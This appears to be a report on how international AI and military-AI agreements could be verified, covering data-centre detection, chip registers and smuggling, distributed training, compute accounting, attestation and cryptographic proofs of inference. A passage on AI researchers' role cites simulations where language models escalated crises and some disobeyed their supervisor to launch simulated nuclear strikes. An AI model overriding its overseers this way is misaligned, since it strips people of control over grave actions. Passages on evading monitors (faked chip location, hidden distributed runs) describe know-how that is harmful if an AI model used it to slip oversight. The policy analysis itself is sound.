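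Another method uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off. A sensor would learn the drone's usual pattern and flag anything unfamiliar. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by the US military in which this approach detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers also alter the radiation, and could trigger false alarms. If each drone were checked daily and one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, a hypothetical rate, a fleet of 10,000 drones would produce about ten false alarms a day.

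Lamberth and Scharre suggest fixing the approved program in the hardware, for example in memory that nobody can rewrite. A country that wanted to cheat would have to replace parts, which takes longer and could leave traces. But a country that wasn't cheating would also have to replace parts to correct mistakes or respond to an enemy's new jamming method. Lamberth and Scharre also worry that monitoring could make a crisis worse. A country that improved its software just before a war might set off an alarm and appear to be breaking the treaty.

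### Rules about what outsiders can see

States could instead limit features that are easy to see and slow to change, such as a weapon's size, range or payload. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that attack people. A treaty that banned only the autonomous ones would be hard to verify, so states could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Finding one would then be enough to show a violation. The INF Treaty similarly banned missiles within its range limits whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads.

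The drawback is that armies would also lose their piloted drones, which have become one of the main weapons on both sides in Ukraine, partly because they are far cheaper than most guided missiles. A country that expected to fight a larger neighbour would give up one of its most affordable defences. The INF Treaty had a similar drawback. By the time the United States withdrew in 2019, American officials were complaining that China, which had never joined, had built large numbers of the conventional missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

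A ban on small armed drones would also be easier to evade than a ban on missiles. A soldier can attach a grenade to a shop-bought drone in minutes, so even if inspectors confirmed that a country had no factory-made attack drones, they might still not know how many it could improvise.

Rules about how weapons behave would let armed forces keep them. States could agree how close an uncrewed warship may come to other ships, or how it must warn them before it fires. The same rules would apply whichever algorithm steered the ship, or if a human did. Other navies could record a violation with radar and cameras. But past compliance would not show how the ship will behave after its next software update.

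A malfunction could also look like a deliberate violation. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. For autonomous ships, Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on handling incidents, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made for their navies in 1972. It could give governments a chance to explain a malfunction before anyone retaliated, though it would not prevent the malfunction itself.

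Restrictions on computing hardware can limit who trains the largest models. Lamberth and Scharre think they could work even if some chips leaked, because a developer needs thousands. But the restrictions reveal very little about a particular weapon. A model that recognises vehicles is small enough for an army to train on a few machines. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. That is 12 halvings, so the computation needed for one of an autonomous drone's main abilities fell by a factor of about 4,000.

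### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and computers through which a leader learns of an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to the forces. A foreign government cannot observe it from outside as it can a drone or a ship. Lamberth and Scharre accept that an adversary probably could not see whether limits on AI there were being followed.

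The Soviet Union showed how well a government can hide such a system. In 1985 it put into service Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Most people in the West first heard of Perimeter in the 1990s.

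Lin (2025), a researcher at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an agreement on AI in weapons and command systems would be very hard to verify, even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors inside a command centre could not tell what a computer was doing unless they saw the code actually running on it, and a determined cheat could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any such agreement would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

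Mittelsteadt's zones are a possible reply, since inspectors could in theory examine only the equipment that transmits a launch order. But a rival who learned how that equipment worked might learn how to block the order, so a government would have good reason to refuse even this limited access. Lin's argument is therefore very strong for nuclear command, but less convincing when he extends it to AI for any military purpose. He cites Lamberth and Scharre as reaching a similar conclusion, although they think verification might be feasible for some military uses.

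Lin thinks restraint can still be worthwhile without verification, because some uses of AI mainly endanger the country that adopts them. In November 1979 a training tape in an American warning computer produced false signs of a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI combining the warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real. But the officers on duty checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, so an AI with a separate connection to the stations might have avoided the error. Either way, a government has reason to guard against this kind of error whatever its rivals do.

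Lin recommends that countries set their own limits and prefer uses of AI where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and they can test it against known facts. AI that predicts when a missile part will fail meets these conditions much better than AI that recommends a response to an attack.

Self-interest does not discourage every dangerous use of AI. If one country used AI to find a rival's missile submarines, the rival might fear that it could no longer retaliate after a first strike. To reassure the rival, the country would have to give up its advantage, and the rival could not check whether it had done so.

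### Promises that nobody can verify

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not binding and included no means of verification. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls the statement an important beginning (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025).

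The best argument for the statement is that governments can follow it without giving up anything they currently want to do. Shanahan finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. A shared promise can still reassure rivals a little and give diplomats a starting point for more detailed talks. It also gives officials who oppose automation something to cite within their own governments.

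States have sometimes kept promises about weapon properties that others cannot see. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban is based on the weapon's purpose, not its power, and the protocol has no inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre consider it successful so far. But armies did not especially value blinding lasers, and using them would leave blinded soldiers as evidence.

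Lamberth and Scharre also note that a treaty's legal status seems to matter less than reciprocity, meaning each side's fear that the other will respond in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This is encouraging for informal promises in general, but a country can't respond to a violation it never discovers. The statement therefore depends on both governments continuing to believe that automated launch decisions are a bad idea. In 1972, the United States wrongly held a similar belief about Soviet biological weapons.

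The statement also covers very little. Lin imagines a fully automated system that collects data from satellites and radars, decides that an attack is under way and recommends a response to the president. The president still makes the decision, but has no other information to base it on. People also tend to trust a computer's conclusions too much, particularly under pressure. Lin therefore prefers the phrase "meaningful human control", which at least raises the question of what the human contributes, though governments have not agreed on what it means.

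Shanahan worries that AI will influence nuclear decisions through systems outside nuclear command. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about an enemy's movements, and the summary might shape the options that reach the president without anyone mentioning the model. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. A government might not know how much it was relying on AI, let alone be able to prove it to a rival. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever analysts use generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. His proposal doesn't need a treaty, but without such records a government would have little to show a treaty inspector.

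### A job for AI researchers

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control because diplomats lack the technical tools. They worry, among other things, that models will escalate conflicts. They cite a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

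These were simulations, and developers have since replaced the models, so the results are weak evidence of how a current military system would behave. But they suggest a problem that did not arise with missile treaties. A government might sincerely promise restraint and then rely on a model that recommended or took an action its leaders had not intended.

Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to define the capabilities that a treaty would prohibit and develop tests for them. Governments would also need to agree which weights, code, training data and logs inspectors could see, and how to protect the secrets in them. Fujimoto and Benz accept that verification may be even harder than it is for the ban on biological weapons, and that it may be too early for a treaty. In the meantime they favour building confidence through openness, such as by sharing information about military AI research. They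 answer doubts about whether states would cooperate by arguing that the obstacles make the danger more urgent, which is a good reason to do the research but doesn't make success more likely.

Fujimoto and Benz also propose monitoring the computing power used for military AI. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and ask researchers to test this. The idea is more plausible for large models that help plan a war than for small ones that guide drones. Fujimoto and Benz hope that limiting the monitoring to military systems would spare civilian developers. But a government could train a military model in a commercial data centre, so monitors would probably have to watch civilian computing as well.

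## Finding the chips, buildings and power behind large AI systems

Monitors of civilian computing would have some very large sites to watch. In Memphis, Tennessee, SpaceXAI runs a data centre called Colossus 2, whose computers can draw about 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Sites like this are the basis of the main reply to the sceptics, which is that developers need heavy industry to make the most capable AI models, even though the models themselves are software.

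Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the case in detail. They divide the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, and argue that compute is the easiest for a government to monitor and restrict. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip that is busy with one person's work can't do someone else's. Sastry and colleagues claim four properties for compute:

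- It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a big building with plenty of power and cooling.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because very few companies can carry out some of the steps in making an advanced chip.

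But they rate finished models low on both detectability and quantifiability, and they accept that a single copy can run on so few chips that nobody could reliably find it. Compute is therefore a proxy for making a powerful model or running one for millions of people, but a poor proxy for most other things people do with AI. It has been useful because the compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, although better algorithms also let developers achieve more with less compute.

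### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American order, in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the H100's peak speed as 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group which believes that building superhuman AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone. At the 40 per cent of peak assumed earlier, the chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

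chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

Sastry and colleagues put the power consumption of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers would need about 41 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 47 megawatts. The computers therefore need roughly 45 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses would bring the whole site to between 55 and 65 megawatts.

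The real figure could be lower. Epoch believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, so half as many chips might be enough. Newer chips also do more work per watt.

Epoch's estimates for November 2026 show how this compares with some of the largest known sites. Epoch converts each site's chips into the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

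| Site | Computing power supply (MW) | Equivalent H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 45 | 32,000 | 90 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 36 days |
| New Carlisle, US | 1,037 | 818,000 | 3.5 days |
| Stargate Abilene, US | 824 | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days |
| Colossus 2, US | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 2 days |

The times assume that every chip at a site works on the same run at 40 per cent of its peak speed, which would rarely happen. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated the same month, lists Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts and ranks New Carlisle first.

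A site with room for more than forty such runs at once is hard to miss, but one big enough for a single run would not stand out. In 2023 the world had roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and about 140 above 100 megawatts. Most did ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. Epoch generally maps a site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts when complete, and says that smaller ones are harder to find. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore apply to training runs that could fit in buildings missing from the best public map.

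### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, then studies satellite images and any permits it can find. It looks for cooling equipment on or beside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. The number and size of the cooling units show how much heat the building can remove, and so roughly how much power its computers can use.

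The method can be accurate. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Epoch expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch's model initially gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was implausible for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

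Outsiders can also use these images to check an owner's claims. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, a satellite image that Epoch published showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The same measurement works on a government violating a treaty, although that government would want its site to look smaller, whereas Musk was exaggerating.

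A better test for a treaty is whether outsiders can follow a site in a rival country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one in Inner Mongolia, building by building. Workers began clearing three areas in October 2023, and Epoch counted only the two that later got the heavy cooling AI chips need. The first building was structurally complete and its moving fans had left coloured smears in a satellite image, so Epoch concluded that it was operating in June 2025. By August 2026 three buildings were running.

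The images did not show any chips, so Epoch infers from what was available at the time that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. It also relies on a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied. Nobody was trying to hide the site. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced in September 2026 that another building had passed a completion check. Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can measure an openly built data centre in China, but it doesn't show that they would find a secret one.

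Epoch now covers 99 sites, which it estimates contain 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 per cent confidence range: 30 to 78 per cent). It mostly covers large American sites opened since 2024, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden. A government with its own satellites and a bigger staff could probably cover more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

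Infrared images could add evidence that a building is in use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers them especially promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. But factories and cryptocurrency mines also give off heat, and mines have similar cooling and electrical equipment because they also run thousands of processors day and night. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but few governments would let a rival fly drones over their industrial sites.

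### Electricity

A large cluster needs a strong grid connection or its own power station. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could obtain grid data through espionage, or measure the supply directly if they have permission. With a reliable figure for the energy reaching a site, governments could estimate the most computation it could have done. Economists have similarly used electricity consumption to question China's official growth figures.

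An analyst needs to know which chips a site runs to convert its megawatts into computation. On Epoch's figures, a megawatt supports the equivalent of about 1,180 H100s at Colossus 2 but only about 480 at Horinger, so an analyst who saw only the electricity bills could be wrong by a factor of about two and a half. Sites also typically use an average of only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity.

Large AI data centres are most easily confused with ordinary ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that non-AI work accounted for over 80 per cent of the electricity data centres used. That share must have fallen since, given how many AI data centres have opened, but power lines look the same whichever kind of computing they supply.

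Power use is an excellent clue to the largest sites. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 homes use, and doubt that such a small load would expose a secret site.

The gap between large and small sites is widening. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. The largest sites are therefore becoming easier to see, even though chips are becoming more efficient. But that efficiency means any fixed amount of computation needs less power each year, which makes it harder to detect.

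### Counting chips instead of buildings

Monitors could avoid much of this searching by registering AI chips as they leave the factory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Scher and Thiergart think monitors could track the chip supply by watching fewer than 20 factories.

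They recommend tracking chips rather than data centres. A rule about data centres would send inspectors into hundreds of buildings that contain no AI chips, including some that run a government's classified networks. A chip register would direct inspectors to the relevant machines.

Nobody has a complete register of AI chips yet. Epoch AI's database of chip sales put the world's total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The figure relies partly on analysts' estimates because manufacturers often don't publish exact sales. Working out who owns the chips takes more guesswork. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide this among them.

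With a good register, monitors could keep accounts much as the IAEA does for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

An error of one per cent in a total of 15 million chips would be 150,000 chips, enough for nearly five training runs like the example. But chips are easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in the pipes of a reprocessing plant, because each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. A register of new chips could in principle be exact, but it would be hard to find the chips that companies had already sold.

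The supply chain is also splitting. Huawei designs its own AI chips, and Chinese factories increasingly make them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) still rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to move data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing speed per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times.

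Sastry and colleagues are still right that chip production is concentrated, but this helps export controls more than it helps a treaty between rivals. The United States can restrict what TSMC and ASML sell to China. It cannot use their sales records to count chips that Huawei makes without those companies, so monitors would need access to Chinese factories. As the United States pushes China further towards its own suppliers, American companies can tell monitors less about China's chips.

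### Smuggling and renting

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty over a scheme in which he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. MIRI put the price of an H100 at about $31,000 in 2025, so this would be about 5,000 chips.

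The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for four training runs like the example if someone gathered them in one place. The range was so wide that outsiders did not know the scale of the trade to within a factor of ten.

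Policy changes can move even more chips. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

A developer can also use chips without owning them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the site alongside its owner, SpaceXAI. These arrangements are normal and legal, but a monitor who knows only the owner can't tell whose model is being trained. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another country to get around controls based on hardware location. The owner of a rented chip can still cut the customer off, so Sastry and colleagues' claim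 about excludability holds, but someone first has to notice what the customer is doing and want to stop it.

This record is some of the sceptics' best evidence, though it comes from export controls, not a treaty. The controls are an American policy that the Chinese government opposes, so it has little reason to help catch smugglers. Under a treaty, both governments would have agreed to account for their chips, and a missing shipment would count against the country that received it. But a government that had decided to cheat could organise the smuggling itself. The export controls have had some effect despite the leaks. Horinger has about a twentieth of Colossus 2's computing capacity, roughly as much as the world's largest site had in August 2024.

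Customs and bank records could help investigators. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in imports of AI chips that a country's declared data centres cannot explain, and for unusually large payments to chip suppliers. But a new cloud company or a dealer building up stock could produce the same patterns. These records would also miss chips made and used in the same country.

Chips could report their own location. MIRI's *Summary* describes how a chip could exchange signals with several servers and measure the delays. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional location software for its customers. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the responses, so the method would need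 much better protection against tampering before rival states could rely on it.

### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, compare their serial numbers with the register and install cameras to detect removals. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this almost immediately, because it needs little new technology. Inspectors would still need other methods to learn what the chips were computing.

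To make inspection less intrusive, MIRI's draft treaty would have states gather their AI chips in declared facilities and, where possible, keep other computers out. This would reduce the security problem that Coe and Vaynman identified, because inspectors would learn less about a government's unrelated work. But chip owners would have to move a great deal of expensive equipment, and many companies keep their AI chips close to ordinary computers because their services use both.

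Inspections of declared sites, however thorough, do not reveal undeclared ones. Monitors would depend largely on intelligence and informants to find those. A large training project needs engineers, electricians, suppliers and managers, any of whom might report it. Wasil and colleagues propose offering informants rewards, legal protection and secure ways to make contact. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million.

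An engineer in China or at a secret American laboratory would face much greater risks than a bank employee who reports their employer. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews, so that staff would not have to seek out inspectors. Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile germ-weapon laboratories that did not exist. An informant who reported a secret AI project might have seen a legal data centre, so monitors would need images, power data or an inspection to confirm the report.

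### Small sites and distributed training

These methods all work best when the chips are in one place. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a state could hide a data centre, although they knew of no hidden AI supercomputer. They warn that detection would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites.

Companies already split training across sites on a limited scale. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres connected by its own fast network. This arrangement would do little to hide a training run, because each site was large and the links between them were specialised. Training over ordinary internet connections is much harder, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights.

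Public experiments have progressed quickly from a small scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the standard formula, this took about 6 × 10²² operations, or about 1/1,700 of the example. In March 2026 another group reported training Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. By the same formula, this took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, still about 1/200 of the example.

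Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to become practical for governments, which could accept some loss of efficiency. They conclude that monitors may eventually have to watch even fairly small groups of chips. MIRI's draft treaty goes much further and would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of taking effect. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, use about 20 kilowatts and cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI describes its numbers as best guesses that need more study.

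The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit low enough to have prohibited Qwen3-8B, which needed about 1.7 × 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s at the rate assumed earlier would take about five years to reach the limit, so a single unregistered group of that size poses little danger. The limit is set low to stop people from combining many such groups.

In April 2026 MIRI decided that the definition still left a gap. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft already prohibited training a model across networks of small sites, but "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". The original threshold measured only how fast a group of chips could calculate. Under the revision, a group also has to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

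MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret distributed run and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI announced them before publishing the full research, so other specialists could not yet check them. The definition needed fixing within a year, which suggests that a real treaty would need a quick way to update its thresholds. MIRI's draft lets the head of the proposed agency change them temporarily without waiting for a vote.

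A limit as low as 16 chips would bring many universities and ordinary companies under international monitoring, whereas Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, partly to protect privacy. Satellites could not help to enforce the limit, because 16 chips would use only about 20 kilowatts, about as much as a row of houses. Monitors would have to rely on the chip register, inspections and informants.

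MIRI thinks a secret network large enough to train a frontier model would almost certainly fail to stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. This argument is strong for a project of that size but weaker for a government that would settle for a less capable model, since fewer people would have to keep the secret.

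## Checking what a known data centre is computing

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and a government has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Inspectors have counted the chips and put cameras on the doors. The government says it uses the chips only to answer customers' questions. It could instead be using them to train a banned model, and the building would look much the same from outside.

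Inspectors can check what a known data centre is computing through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and inspectors check the entries. The operator then has to show that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation.

unverified chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 6.9 million, the other 300,000 would allow about 4 × 10²³ operations at the rate assumed earlier for an H100. That is under half of the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but the same gap each month would add up to more than the limit over three months.

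Several ways of checking the entries go back to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard University. Under his proposal, chips would occasionally store a hash of the model weights held in their memory. Developers would keep records of each training run detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of it. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and check that each one came from a declared and permitted run. Governments would track chip sales to prevent anyone from building up an unregistered stock.

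### Chips that report on themselves

Attestation is meant to give inspectors a reason to believe a log from the other side's machine. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where ordinary software can't read it. When the machine starts, it computes hashes of the software it is loading, and the chip signs them with the key. An inspector anywhere can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compare the hashes with those of approved software. If the approved software includes a logging program, the inspector has some reason to trust its log.

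Attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software, and it reveals only the hashes and the contents of the log. It can't show that the approved software is free of flaws, or that nobody has opened the chip and extracted its key.

Companies already use the technique commercially. Nvidia's recent AI chips offer "confidential computing", which protects data from the machine's owner while the chip works on it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements in which confidential computing slowed an H100 chip by 2.9 per cent with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4 per cent with only one. *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a piece of code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without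 any of them seeing the others' data.

Harack thinks the approach is good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it might be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Nvidia lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope for the H100's protections, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Under a treaty, the chips would sit for years in a building controlled by the government with the most to gain from such an attack.

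### Watching the traffic between chips

When many chips train a model together, they have to keep combining their adjustments to its weights. For Qwen3-8B, one set of adjustments takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about four kilobytes.

Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to make large training runs impractical. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. A connection of one megabyte per second could carry about 250 such answers a second but would need more than four hours to send one set of adjustments. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the cables but would not need to see any code, so the operator would reveal very little. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology.

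A single group of chips could still be used to train a model under the limit. At the usual rate, 128 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit. An operator that wanted to use the same chips for a large, legal training run would need permission to rewire the building.

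Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that a computer can check whether it fits the declared work, would give inspectors more information. But the copied data could include parts of the model, and the operator would have to be sure that the tap wasn't sending them abroad. Baker, Kulp and colleagues say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that both sides would need to vet the taps. They list the design of suitable taps and the analysis of the data as unsolved problems.

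A related idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or decide which other chips it may communicate with. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya, who works at MIRI, describes a design meant to avoid the need for electronics that both sides trust. He calls it a working draft, published so that specialists can find its mistakes. Data would enter and leave the building on optical fibres. A glass splitter with no electronics would send a copy of the light to the inspectors' own computer inside the building. That computer would receive all this data but could send out only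 hashes, and the operator would check each hash before it left.

The inspectors could later pick any of the hashes and ask for proof of where the output came from. In a sealed room, computers belonging to each side would receive the weights and the original question, run the model again and compare the result with the hash. Only a verdict would leave the room. The design suits inference, where each answer has a clear beginning and end. Training is harder to check this way because a long time can pass between saved copies of the model, and the inspectors would have to repeat all the training in between.

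### Re-running a sample of the work

Cankaya's sealed room relies on recomputation, which was also central to Shavit's proposal. During a training run, the operator would save the weights at intervals and immediately send the inspectors a hash of each saved copy. The inspectors would later choose an interval at random, and the operator would have to provide the training data, the code and the weights saved at the start of that interval. A computer would then repeat the training up to the next saved copy. If the hash of the result matched the one the operator had sent, the operator had described that part of the run correctly.

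Inspectors need to re-run only a few of the declared jobs. If one per cent of the jobs are false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, by the same formula as for overloaded missiles. A larger site does not require more checks. One per cent of Colossus 2 equals about 15,000 H100s, which would need more than six months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors making 300 checks a day would almost certainly find a false entry in the first week, provided that a re-run exposes every false entry it covers.

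In practice an honest operator might fail the test. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the chips in a busy data centre don't always use the same order. The hashes would then not match. Developers can force the chips to use a fixed order, but this usually slows them down. Researchers have also reproduced training runs exactly across three types of Nvidia processor, but the largest model had only 117 million weights.

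For inference, inspectors can use a check that tolerates rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores a fingerprint of some of a model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Someone with the same model can run the answer through it and see whether the values are close enough to match. This is much faster than producing the answer, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. In tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the tests covered ordinary substitutions, and a state would have specialists working full-time on ways to fool the check.

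An operator might be able to hide work without giving a false answer, by declaring a wasteful program that does what the operator says it does, then finishing it with half the registered chips. The other half would be free for something else. Inspectors therefore have to estimate how many chip-hours a job should need, and perhaps compare the estimate with power meter readings. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems, along with detecting code and data written to deceive a re-run.

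Recomputation also requires the operator to hand over weights, data and code to the computer in the sealed room, so both governments would have to trust that computer. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order".

### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof lets an inspector check a computation without repeating it or seeing the weights. The most ambitious example so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as free software in early November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes it as a prototype for proving that a specific model produced a specific reply. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

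They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. The process has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a file of 6.5 megabytes that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. Making the file takes about 39 minutes, and it then covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. For each request, the prover runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. It expresses the calculation as equations that hold only if each step follows correctly from the one before.
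3. The prover condenses the evidence that the equations hold into a proof of about 19 megabytes, masked so that it gives away nothing about the weights.
4. A customer or inspector checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

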